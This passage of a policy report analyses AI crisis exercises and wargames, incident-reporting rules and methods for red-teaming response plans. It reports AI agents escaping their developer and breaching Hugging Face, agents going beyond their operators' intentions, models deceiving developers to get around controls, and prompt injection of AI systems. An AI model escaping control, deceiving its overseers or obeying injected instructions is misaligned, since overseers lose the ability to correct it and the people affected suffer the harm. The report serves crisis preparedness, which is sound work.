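The Institute for Security and Technology held its simulation on 8 April 2025, alongside a symposium at Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies in Washington. Players had to consider a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, signs of foreign interference, and whether China had developed AGI. An American agency might therefore face an accident, sabotage or an attempt to steal the model, and would need to contact someone different first in each case.

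One attendee, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for any of these events. The institute concluded that existing ways of handling crises may not suit such fast and ambiguous threats. An attendee's comment and the organisers' impressions are weak evidence for this, although players in RAND's exercises also found they lacked plans. Huang doubted that anyone could write a plan for every possible threat, and he is probably right. But a government could still agree in advance on first steps that make sense for many of them, as the Robot Insurgency players tried to do.

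The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes in *Red Kraken* a wargame it held on 21 July 2026 with members of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China. Republicans and Democrats together played the US government. An AI agent called Red Kraken, trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played China.

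The game's scenario began in summer 2027, with Chinese forces effectively sealing off Taiwan during a huge military exercise. American leaders couldn't tell whether China wanted to intimidate Taiwan, blockade it or invade, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*. US intelligence had detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that would carry American troops and supplies. Players had to decide which networks to defend, how closely to work with the companies that ran them, and whether moving forces would deter China or make things worse.

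Each side had a limited number of tokens to spread across ten targets. Five targets were physical or traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved newer weaknesses, such as stolen login details and prompt injection (tricking an AI system into following an attacker's instructions). A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

Over three moves, the Americans defended widely, while Red Kraken concentrated its attacks:

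1. It hit West Coast ports, causing delays of three to five days.
2. It attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT services that connect shippers, carriers and government customers.
3. It went after undefended AI systems that forecast demand and schedule cargo, corrupting the information that people would use to make decisions.

The last move is the most interesting for response planning because a scheduling system that sends cargo to the wrong place may look like ordinary incompetence for days, while a closed port is obvious. CSIS recommends that the government map the commercial software, cloud companies and AI systems that military transport depends on, and keep manual procedures ready.

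The rules probably made a wide defence look weak. If each side has 30 tokens and the defender puts 3 on each of ten targets, an attacker who knows this can win five of them by putting 6 on each. Real attackers also choose where to concentrate, but a port's security doesn't work like a pile of tokens, and the game can't measure how much protection a given budget would buy.

CSIS also says the game demonstrated how effectively an AI agent can mimic Beijing. The agent did adapt to the players' choices, which is useful in an opponent, but nobody compared its moves with what Chinese planners would do. The game is therefore better evidence that the agent played capably than that it imitated China accurately. CSIS's recommendation that Congress test draft laws against such an agent is still worth trying, because an opponent can find flaws in a bill without imitating China perfectly.

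In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* that the organisers of a later Taiwan exercise wanted Washington to prepare for cyberattacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taiwan without setting off open war. The exercise dealt with cyber conflict rather than an AI catastrophe, but like FlowGPT, it raises the difficulty that an attacker can do a lot of damage while staying below the level at which a government decides it has a crisis.

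### Would China believe it?

Players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency wanted the US and Chinese governments to set up a private channel in advance for dealing with a rogue AI agent. But everyone in the room was American, so the exercise did not test whether Chinese officials would take a call or believe what they were told.

DefenseScoop (2024) reports on an unofficial dialogue between experts from the United States and China that included a role-play between two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. In the role-play, one country's weapon hits the other's aircraft and kills the pilot. Part of the exercise was to prove that an algorithm was at fault and that nobody had intended the strike. The participants soon realised that neither side would believe such a claim in a relationship as tense as the one between the United States and China.

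This makes a back channel less reassuring. Suppose an American company's agents escape and damage Chinese power stations. Washington can telephone Beijing within minutes and say it was an accident, but it would say the same if it had ordered the attack. A claim of innocence needs support that a guilty government couldn't easily provide, such as access to the company's logs. Support could also come from technical work that both sides did beforehand so that each could check the other's account. The official who described the role-play also stressed the need for extensive earlier work on safety standards and transparency.

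Sharing the logs that would prove an accident might also reveal how the model works or which Chinese systems it got into. The two governments would need to decide before a crisis what they could safely show each other.

Other writers also doubt that a hotline would be enough. China-US Focus questions its value for AI incidents because earlier crisis links between China and the United States have had problems. It describes simulations as an especially valuable part of past expert exchanges. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing dialogue modelled partly on the two countries' existing agreement to discuss military safety at sea. It says such talks can last if they are held regularly, cover a narrow subject and give both sides something useful.

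Brookings recommends the more modest step of continuing contact between technical experts in the two governments. It considers a full crisis mechanism with agreed red lines too ambitious for the next phase of talks. Regular contact is useful because an engineer in Beijing is more likely to accept an explanation from a counterpart who has been right before.

The politics have become somewhat more favourable to cooperation since RAND ran its exercises. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the American and Chinese leaders agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI. In November, Representative James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, argued that China, like the United States, didn't want rogue agents attacking its water systems, according to *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI* (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026). Shared interests make cooperation possible,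 but they don't help either government determine whether a particular attack was an accident.

The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 shows that practical help can cross borders faster than diplomacy. Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agent. But anyone can use an open-source model without asking a government, so the incident doesn't show that the US and Chinese governments could work together under pressure.

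Unofficial talks continue on loss of control and AI-enabled cyber and biological threats, according to Tsinghua CISS. A useful next step would be to run Robot Insurgency with one group in Washington and another in Beijing. Each group would receive only its own country's evidence, and the groups could communicate only through the channel their governments actually have. The organisers could record when the first message arrived, whether the recipients believed it, and what would have made them believe it sooner.

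### Which failures recur?

The exercises cover quite different crises, but players repeatedly ran into some of the same problems. The table lists the two Washington simulations separately because they tested different things.

| Failure | What players lacked | Exercises that point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Early warning of harm, or of which systems it had reached | Viral Uplift; to a lesser extent Robot Insurgency |
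| Classification | Agreement on the cause, seriousness or nature of the event | All four sets of RAND exercises; the Institute for Security and Technology's simulation; the CSIS wargame |
| Authority | A workable way to order a shutdown or act against a company | Robot Insurgency and the European exercises; to a lesser extent Two Moonshots |
| Information | Facts held by private companies | Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and the European exercises; the CSIS wargame in its recommendations |
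| Allies and rivals | Ways to act quickly with other governments and be believed by them | Robot Insurgency and the European exercises; the Green-Land role-play on being believed |

The finding with the broadest support is that players struggled to classify the event. They had trouble deciding whether they faced war or a software failure, routine crime or a national crisis, real AGI or a company's exaggeration. Four of the six exercises in the classification row come from RAND and use the same format, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate teams would be, but the difficulty also appeared in exercises that RAND didn't design. The exercises may still overstate the difficulty, because organisers like ambiguous crises, which make for better discussions, and a real event might be more obvious.

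The evidence on access to information is nearly as good. The companies in these scenarios know what their models can do, where their machines are and which networks have failed, and the government has to ask them. A reporting agreement would help when a company already has the answer, but not when nobody has tested the model properly, so the European officials also wanted independent technical experts.

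The case for better detection comes mainly from what players requested in Viral Uplift. In these exercises the first briefing tells players that something has gone wrong, so none of them measures how long a government would take to notice. An exercise could measure this by hiding a few early signs among a week of ordinary reports and leaving players to find them.

The findings about authority are also narrower than they may look. Players often didn't know whether the government could stop a machine or a model, or found it politically painful to try. They were less likely to discover that two agencies both claimed the power to give an order, because a single committee advising one president tends to smooth over such disputes. These disputes would emerge more easily if players representing different agencies sat in separate rooms.

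Several of the more specific findings have only one source. The finding that a government may be embarrassed to act against a developer it backs comes from the FlowGPT scenario, although many governments now support national AI companies and could face the same problem. Biological surveillance came first in ten runs, but all ten used the same virus scenario. The finding that it is hard to persuade a rival that an attack was accidental comes from one role-play about a single pilot's death. The two governments would have far more to doubt in each other's accounts if an AI agent had shut down a city's water supply.

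## What do exercises show about companies, governments and civil society?

Officials in RAND's exercises often needed information or help that only a company could provide. Real AI crises would probably raise the same difficulty, because no single organisation has everything a response requires. An example would be a crisis in which agents built on a commercial AI model start changing the chemical doses at a dozen water companies.

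| Who | What they can do alone | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Study how the model behaves and shut down the copies it hosts | Records from the water companies, and help from anyone else who hosts the model |
| Water companies | Switch to dosing by hand | A warning, and some idea of what the agents will try next |
| Government | Order companies to act, if it has a legal power that fits | Most of the facts |
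| Civil society, such as unions, churches, charities and doctors' associations | Reach people who don't believe the government or the companies | An account they are willing to repeat |

*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) argues that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of advanced AI in time. Private companies do most of the leading research, the technology moves faster than policy, and much of the harm would occur in places the state doesn't directly control.

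Each organisation might also withhold what it knows, as in Robot Insurgency. The water companies, for example, would want to test the water before alarming the public. When only officials take part in an exercise, someone has to guess how the companies would behave. The European ministers had a similar problem with FlowGPT, because they had only the developer's account of its risks.

### CISA's exercises with industry

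In June 2024, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran a four-hour exercise through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with industry. More than 50 AI experts from American agencies, foreign governments and companies met at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, to work through a simulated cyberattack involving a critical AI system, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. The companies included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir.

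The clearest result was modest. Clayton Romans, the JCDC's associate director, told Axios that the exercise helped CISA work out whom to contact at the companies, and helped the companies work out whom to contact in government. That is enough to justify a half-day exercise. If ten AI companies and five agencies each need a contact at every organisation on the other side, 50 pairs of people have to find each other and keep their details current. Going through one hub would reduce that to 15 links, but the reliability of all 15 would depend on the hub's staffing and budget.

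The exercise lasted four hours and had 50 participants, which left each less than five minutes to speak on average, so it can't have tested anyone's procedures in much depth. One participant, Kyle Wilhoit of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described it as a chance to talk about current threats and speculate about future ones, which sounds more like a workshop than a rehearsal.

In the second exercise, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their operations tried out CISA's draft playbook for working together on AI security incidents, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. This order of work was sensible because the first exercise helped identify what the playbook should cover, and the second let its intended users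 test a draft while CISA could still change it.

CISA's summary lists the exercises' aims but not their results, so it is less clear what they found. Three of the four aims mention information sharing, which Lucas thought too broad to examine in one exercise. CISA initially kept the first incident secret but has since made the scenario available, so other organisations can run it.

Both exercises also dealt with cyber incidents, in which a company whose AI system is attacked usually wants help. But a developer whose own model has escaped may be sued, so even if it knows whom to call at CISA, it might ask its lawyers first unless the law requires otherwise. An exercise could test this by giving the developer's players evidence that their model is probably responsible and letting them choose when to tell anyone.

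### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

CISA's participants were all on the same side, but in *Intelligence Rising* companies and governments compete, and their interests often conflict. This structured game grew out of the early role-plays by Avin and his colleagues. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours of play, that three senior facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

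In each turn, the two government teams and two company teams decide how to use their AI researchers, and each team can take up to two policy actions that it devises itself. Every team commits to its choices before learning the others' choices, and it can keep some of its own secret. The facilitator then works out what happens, using each team's scores for budget, soft power, hard power and cyber power.

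Research advances along a set path towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll determines whether it is safe.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that when research is public, technology companies almost always race each other. The companies spend a good deal of time telling governments how important AI safety is, but often give it low priority in their own research. Some try to get governments to pay for it. As the most advanced systems come within reach, the companies hurriedly add the safety work they skipped.

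This is the free-rider problem that Mengesha describes. In the game, several teams often reach the most advanced level in the final turn. Each rolls separately for safety, and the other teams' precautions can't make up for one unsafe system. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is 64% with two teams and 51% with three.

Governments tend to respond late. In most games, companies create new problems faster than governments can plan for them, and government policies soon become outdated. In some games, a government does take strong action on safety in the first few turns, but then shifts its attention to other goals.

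### When corporate and national interests clash

The teams usually form national blocs, though in different ways. The Chinese government and the Chinese company often spend most of their turns at the same table and act almost as one team without being told to. The American government has to spend its early turns persuading American companies to join it. They often argue about using AI in autonomous weapons, and usually settle the argument with a deal over policy or resources.

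The US government might therefore have to bargain with a company to get it to switch something off in a crisis. Players in RAND's Day After exercises only make recommendations, so the exercises leave out most of this bargaining.

Governments usually bring about cooperation on safety by taking over a company or forming a partnership with it. Players find a full takeover easier in China and a partnership easier in the United States. Even then, the parties struggle to trust one another, because most teams use underhand tactics in private while condemning them in public. In one example, a company signs a treaty that bars it from advanced research until the safety work is complete, then continues the research in secret.

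Theft is also among the most common events in these exercises. Teams steal one another's algorithms and model weights, sometimes by hacking and sometimes by bribing staff. The developer can't shut down a stolen copy, so a plan for suspending a dangerous model should probably include checking whether anyone has stolen it, which is a job for intelligence agencies as well as the developer.

The games often end violently or in a rush. In quite a few, the bloc that is falling behind attacks the leading one to stop it from finishing. In others, the two governments negotiate under time pressure, and one or both break the agreement in the closing minutes. The best results come when players recognise the danger early, build trust over years and agree on ways to verify that everyone keeps their promises. The facilitator usually still rolls the dice at the end of those games, because an agreement to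 go slowly doesn't guarantee that anyone has solved the technical problem.

### How much did the designers build in?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead and leave governments to deal with the consequences, unless governments take the initiative. The finding that companies outpace governments is therefore partly a product of the rules. Each government can take only two policy actions per turn, which makes it harder to keep up. The rules also encourage racing by letting individual teams win, although players have a reason to hold back because everybody can also lose.

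The players' decisions, though made in a game, are more informative than the speed of the technology because the designers didn't script them. Governments could have acted early but mostly didn't. The Chinese teams merged and the companies broke their treaties without being instructed to.

The facilitators' judgement also affects the results. All three helped design the game, decide which actions succeed, and are among the paper's four authors. They acknowledge these limits and say they sometimes ruled differently on questions such as how to handle the nationalisation of a company or how safe an advanced system was. Both questions bear directly on the clash between companies and states, so a different facilitator might have produced a different pattern.

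The records are also incomplete, because the facilitators filled in a form after only 17 of the 43 games (40%). To reduce the influence of any one person's memory, the fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any games, had each facilitator list lessons separately before the three of them grouped the lessons together. This was a reasonable precaution, but the facilitators had been exchanging lessons for years, so their lists were not independent, and nobody can now recover what happened in the unrecorded games. Phrases such as "often" and "in most games" in the paper are usually estimates from memory.

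Most of the players already knew something about AI. In at least 25 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups:

| Type of group | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tank or non-governmental organisation | 7 |
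| University course | 7 |
| Non-academic training course | 6 |
| Student group | 6 |
| AI company | 4 |
| Academic group | 3 |
| Insurance company | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

Expert players can choose more realistic actions, but they may also act out a familiar story about an AI race. The table has no category for government departments, so any officials who played as a group are among the three listed under "other". More games took place in Britain than anywhere else, and none of the in-person games took place in China. The picture of a Chinese government that works smoothly with its companies probably comes largely from how people elsewhere imagine it.

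Elections often disrupted the US team's strategy, which the facilitators saw as a real obstacle to managing catastrophic risk. They also noticed that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other, so some of the disruption may have come from the role-play.

Running the games made the facilitators more worried that an AI race could lead to war, and led them to think that a deal guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states would be critical. They may have learned this from watching hundreds of players, but anyone who spends four years running a game about a dangerous race is likely to worry more about races, whether or not the game is accurate.

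In *Intelligence Rising*, a dice roll decides whether the AI can be trusted. In the game that Adler played, based on the scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen wrote for the AI Futures Project, a person plays the AI and can deceive the other players. Both games run too fast to show how companies and governments would handle the first two days of a crisis.

### What AI companies rehearse in private

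The leading developers also hold their own exercises. In October 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a large cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water.

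But the exercises she describes deal mainly with a political revolt against the companies. The companies' planning focuses on educating members of Congress. The executives know that regulation can't pass now, and they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after the first disaster.

Preparing for political fallout is different from preparing to contain an attack. Suppose someone uses a company's model to cut off power to a large city.

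| | Rehearsing containment | Rehearsing political fallout |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Which copies of the model are involved, and who can stop them? | What will Congress propose, and how should the company respond? |
| People needed | Engineers, cloud providers, power companies, emergency officials | Executives, lawyers, lobbyists, press officers |
| Success | The attack ends sooner and hurts fewer people | Congress passes better laws, or laws that suit the company |
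| How to check in advance | Time a shutdown on a test system | Very difficult |

Political preparation isn't necessarily cynical. Legislators write laws quickly after a disaster, and those who already understand the technology will probably write better ones. A company also has to explain itself to the public during an attack, and it will do that badly if nobody has practised. But success in the last column of the table can be either political or practical, and a company that has learned to get the laws it wants may be no better at restoring the city's power.

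According to Curi, the planners assume that Democrats would move fast to shut down AI after a disaster but would run into obstacles. Many members of Congress don't understand AI well, slowing the construction of AI infrastructure could damage the economy, and anyone can already download capable models. These difficulties are real, but a company would also use them to argue against strict regulation, so an exercise based on them could easily become practice for lobbying.

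The two kinds of rehearsal could support each other. A bill to require a kill switch on advanced AI has support from both parties and some of the industry, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems. A containment exercise could show which copies of a model a switch would stop, how long that would take, and which hospitals or banks would lose service. Companies that want to educate Congress could present these findings, which would be more useful than their own opinions of the bill.

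Some parts of the story are better supported than others. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi on the record that the company runs "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of possible scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable". The statement confirms that OpenAI runs exercises, but it doesn't identify the participants or describe any findings. Anthropic declined to comment, which isn't evidence either way.

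The claim that the planning centres on Congress comes from unnamed sources, who may well have first-hand knowledge. But readers can't tell how many companies the sources work for, or whether they know about exercises elsewhere in those companies. A policy team will naturally describe policy exercises, even if the security team is practising shutdowns. The story is therefore decent evidence that companies rehearse their political response, but very weak evidence that they neglect containment.

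Many insiders also told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement, since a company can rehearse an event without predicting it, and its employees can hold their own views. The insiders know a lot about AI, but some work for companies that want Congress's attention now. It will be clear by October 2027 whether they were right.

### Exercises that include business and civil society

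Executives who rehearse a public revolt among themselves have to guess what the public would do. RAND has tried to include a wider range of people. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. The two scenarios are called "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society".

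Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of a job quickly enough to overwhelm existing safety nets. The report's main conclusion is that the disruption could move too fast for any tool the government now has. All 26 games modelled economic disruption, so players were bound to talk about jobs, and the games can't show how fast jobs would actually disappear. But they do suggest that people from quite different organisations doubt that unemployment benefits and retraining schemes could cope.

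The players also asked what society would need if "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse". Legitimacy here means people's acceptance that those in charge have the right to make decisions for them. It rarely comes up in cyberattack exercises, where players tend to assume that the public will follow instructions.

Suppose an AI company whose software schedules staff at hundreds of hospitals is about to fail. The government decides to rescue it, which may be the safest choice for patients. But thousands of hospital clerks have just lost their jobs to that software. Their union calls a strike against the rescue, the nurses refuse to cross the picket line, and the hospitals close anyway. A group of officials could spend two hours discussing the legal and technical details of the rescue without anyone mentioning the clerks.

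Sytsma reports the results of the two scenarios together, so it is hard to tell what the business and civil society players added. RAND could find out by giving the same crisis to one group of officials and to another that also included union leaders, employers and charity workers, then checking which problems only the second group raised.

Cibralic and colleagues go further into what these organisations could do before a crisis. They base their framework on published research, interviews and five RAND exercises, and describe the findings as early. It gives people outside government three jobs:

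- **Managing technical risk.** Leading developers, cloud companies and others that use AI for high-risk purposes would have staff dedicated to AI risk, formal routes for escalating problems, and written arguments for why their systems are safe. Smaller companies would start by naming a responsible executive, listing where they use AI, sorting those uses by risk, and making sure that a person can override the important ones.
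- **Rewarding safety.** Large customers, investors and insurers would include safety in their contracts and checks, so that careful developers win more business.
- **Keeping society stable.** Employers, unions, charities and community groups would help people who lose their jobs, prepare their areas for shocks, and provide information that people trust.

Much of this is prevention or long-term preparation, but some of it would help in the first hours of a crisis. The players in Robot Insurgency wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable facilities but couldn't identify them. If every water company kept a list of the AI systems it used, an official could ask which companies ran a particular model and might get an answer within hours, instead of waiting for each company to start looking after the attack began. A human override would also help early on, provided that someone on every shift knows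 how to use it.

The framework includes only actions that are possible under current laws and market conditions, so organisations could start straight away, but most could also decline. Insurers may be best placed to change that. An insurer that covers 60 hospitals has to pay if they all fail together, so it has its own reason to ask each one for a list of its AI systems and a tested override before setting a price. A customer who merely prefers a careful supplier has much less reason to insist.

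### Who is missing from the room?

Most accounts of AI crisis exercises don't mention civil society among the players. Girven lists policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders as participants in RAND's first 52 sessions. The Canadian scenario workshop drew people from government, academia and business, according to Cass-Beggs and da Mota. CISA's participants came from industry and governments, and the players in RAND's European exercises were senior officials.

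These descriptions are broad, so a "researcher" might work for a charity. There are also clear exceptions besides RAND's own games. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) describes a three-day event with discussions, scenario exercises and tabletop simulations. The participants included faith communities and labour advocates as well as policymakers and national security experts.

Seven of the groups that played *Intelligence Rising* consisted of staff from think tanks and non-governmental organisations, but the game has no role for civil society. Its four teams represent governments and technology companies, so a charity worker who takes part has to play a president or a chief executive.

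The designers did try other roles in early versions, but teams that could neither develop advanced AI nor govern it had very little to do and rarely changed the outcome. Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore think adding more of them might make only a marginal difference. That is a fair reason to leave them out of a game about who builds the most powerful AI first, but it applies less well to emergencies, in which a union, for example, can decide whether its members will work through the weekend at a water plant that may be unsafe.

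Without these players, exercises tend to hide problems with practical knowledge, consent and trust. A health minister may assume that hospitals can go back to paper records if their software fails, while a nurse may know that only two people on her ward have ever used them. A plan may also depend on people who have never agreed to their part in it. Players in Robot Insurgency disagreed about what the government should tell the public, but no one in the exercise could report how the public had reacted.

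There are good reasons to keep some exercises small. Officials may not speak frankly about weak defences in front of outsiders, companies don't want their vulnerabilities made public, and some briefings are classified. Larger groups also leave everyone less time to talk, as happened in the CISA exercise. And one union leader, priest or chief executive can't speak for all union members, churchgoers or companies.

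Organisers can avoid most of these problems by holding a separate session. In the water crisis, officials and companies would play for an hour and write a warning to the public. A facilitator would then take only the warning to a doctor, a union representative, a religious leader and someone from a tenants' group in a second room. They would say whether they would pass it on, what they would change and what questions they would expect. They would not see classified briefings or learn about companies' weak points.

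After 20 minutes the facilitator takes the answers back. If the warning tells people to boil their water and the doctor points out that boiling doesn't remove the chemical, the officials have to correct their advice during the attack. If the union representative refuses to send members into the plants until someone proves that the dosing pumps are under human control, the water companies may have no one to carry out their planned switch to dosing by hand.

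## How can a response plan be red-teamed?

A red team systematically looks for false assumptions in a response plan. The doctor who points out that boiling water won't remove the chemical has found one by reading a single page. A red team can start with just a written plan and a few people who didn't write it.

Suppose an AI developer's plan for an escaped model reads: "The monitoring system alerts the security lead, who stops the model, warns any affected companies and notifies the government." The red team would go through five steps.

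1. Write down every assumption in the plan, including those its writers thought too obvious to mention. Here, the monitor has to notice the escape, the security lead has to be reachable, somebody has to know which companies the model has entered, and an official has to answer the phone.
2. Ask what would make each assumption false. The security lead might be on a flight, or the official might have changed jobs in the spring.
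3. Give two or three people the task of arguing that the plan has failed, using the most damaging of those answers.
4. Trace the consequences. If the lead is on a flight, can her deputy stop the model, and does the deputy know that?
5. Revise the plan, then let the same people attack the new version.

The first assumption on that list has already failed once. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, examines the July breach. OpenAI apparently didn't know that its models had broken into Hugging Face until about a week later, when Hugging Face described the attack publicly. Under the plan above, nobody acts until the monitor sends an alert, so OpenAI would have warned Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack itself.

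One inexpensive revision is to give outsiders a way to report problems with a developer's model and to have someone on duty to read the reports. The US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA recommend such a channel in their joint guidance for developers, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).

A red team can find more faults in a response plan than anyone will fix, so it should start with the assumptions that most of the plan depends on. Among those, it should first check the ones that are easiest to test, such as whether an emergency number works, which takes one call.

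### The key-assumptions check and the premortem

Government handbooks contain procedures for these steps. *A Tradecraft Primer*, which the US intelligence community published in 2009, describes the key-assumptions check, in which analysts write down their current judgement and every premise behind it, stated or not. They ask why each premise must be true and whether it would hold in all conditions, and they keep only those the judgement needs. They then ask what information would make them give up each remaining premise.

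The Primer's example is the 2002 hunt for a sniper around Washington. Many people assumed that the killer was a white man acting alone and driving a white van. The snipers were a man and a teenage boy, both black, in a blue car. People could have recognized that the van was a guess without any secret information, but someone had to write it down as a guess first.

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem, which the US Army's *Red Team Handbook* teaches. The leader announces, as a fact, that the plan has failed disastrously. Everyone spends a few minutes working alone to list reasons for the failure, and the leader goes round the room taking one reason from each person until the lists run out. For the developer's plan, the leader might say, "It is March, and the model ran for nine days after we found out. Why?" The lawyer might write that nobody had told her she could approve a shutdown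 by phone. A press officer might write that only the sales team has an up-to-date customer list.

In a premortem, announcing that the plan has failed makes criticism easier, because a junior employee who explains the failure is doing what the boss asked. This approach has some experimental support. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found in 1989 that people explained an event more fully when they took it as certain than when it was only possible. Fuller explanations aren't necessarily correct, though, and a premortem can't produce a reason that nobody in the room knows.

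The check goes through what is in the plan, so it suits technical dependencies and legal powers. The premortem starts from the disaster and can reveal problems the plan never mentions, such as exhausted staff or a feud between two departments. The two exercises together take about a day.

### What plans are there to attack?

Hengesbaugh (2026) writes in *Thought for the week* that companies have tested their cyber plans in exercises and real attacks, but that not many have updated them for AI incidents. This is his impression as a lawyer who works on data and cyber matters, not a survey finding.

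The US government's general plan for cyber emergencies dates from 2016. According to Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, CISA released a draft update in December 2024 with a scale from level zero (white) to level five (black). Black means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of government or American lives. The scale measures consequences, so officials can use it before they know whether a person or an AI agent is responsible.

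The draft also sets out roles for federal agencies, state and local governments, companies and civil society. But CISA (2025) stresses that the draft isn't a step-by-step manual and couldn't be, because every incident is different. That is reasonable, but it leaves a red team with few specific steps to test. If a plan says that agencies will "coordinate", a red team can't show on paper that the plan would fail, so it would first have to ask each agency what it thinks it has agreed to do.

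Work on AI itself has been slower. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to get AI into incident-response standards. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) called the plan a high-level blueprint that left open questions about how to carry it out and under what authority. Ten months after the plan's release, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, were still "sketching the problem space" for NIST. They separated attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems cause, and took their working definition of the attacks from CISA's playbook.

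The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA deals with the second problem, at least for developers. It contains ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of what the government now calls "super intelligence". These include deciding in advance how to respond to defined scenarios, running drills, building ways to stop an agent quickly, and notifying the government. Red teams can check a developer's plan against these practices, but the guidance doesn't cover how the officials who are notified should respond, and they need a plan too.

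A red team could also attack the guidance's assumption that responders will know whether anyone instructed the agent's actions. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. If a criminal hid instructions in a web page that the agent read, the guidance doesn't treat the event as primarily a control incident. A bank whose agent starts sending money to strangers won't know on the first morning which of these has happened. If separate teams handle control incidents and hacking, the bank has to work out the cause before it can decide which team to call. It could avoid this by giving both teams the same instructions for the first hour.

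It is also unclear who would lead for the government. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that public discussion of President Trump's new task force has left out CISA, and that experts think the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA may have an unannounced role, since it had helped write the guidance only weeks earlier, but a water company in trouble can't rely on a role that hasn't been made public.

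Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in September that AI agents had gone beyond their operators' intentions in several incidents over the summer, and acknowledged that the government's own AI Security Institute was among the organisations reporting them (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). Five weeks later, he said "we are developing our plans" for how government should respond when agents cause serious harm (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that such an incident could develop faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle. Because the plan is still being drafted, British officials could bring in a red team now, before any department's reputation is tied to it.

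### When does the government find out?

Many response plans begin with the developer reporting an incident. California and the European Union now require such reports, but their deadlines suit investigators better than emergency responders.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026 | The AI Act, with a voluntary code of practice that fills in the details |
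| Who hears | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Under the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |

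Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* that the Californian law counts loss of control among the incidents developers must report. The definition covers only loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

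The Hugging Face breach is a good test case. Nobody died or was hurt, so a developer's lawyers could argue that California's main clause didn't apply. The European code's five-day limit looks more relevant. But both deadlines run from when the developer finds out, and OpenAI seems to have found out after about a week. A report at the European deadline would arrive around day 12, and one at California's normal deadline around day 22. A plan that assumes officials will know within hours can't rely on either reporting duty and needs other sources, such as victims, cloud companies and employees.

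Neither the United States nor Britain has a national duty to report AI incidents, but both governments are considering changes. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill before Congress, would require disclosure of significant incidents nationwide, and CNAS wants reporting to cover models that companies use only internally. British ministers are looking at how organisations could report near misses, according to Narayan. These reports would be especially useful to red teams because near misses show which assumptions almost failed.

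### Four proposals for responding to loss of control

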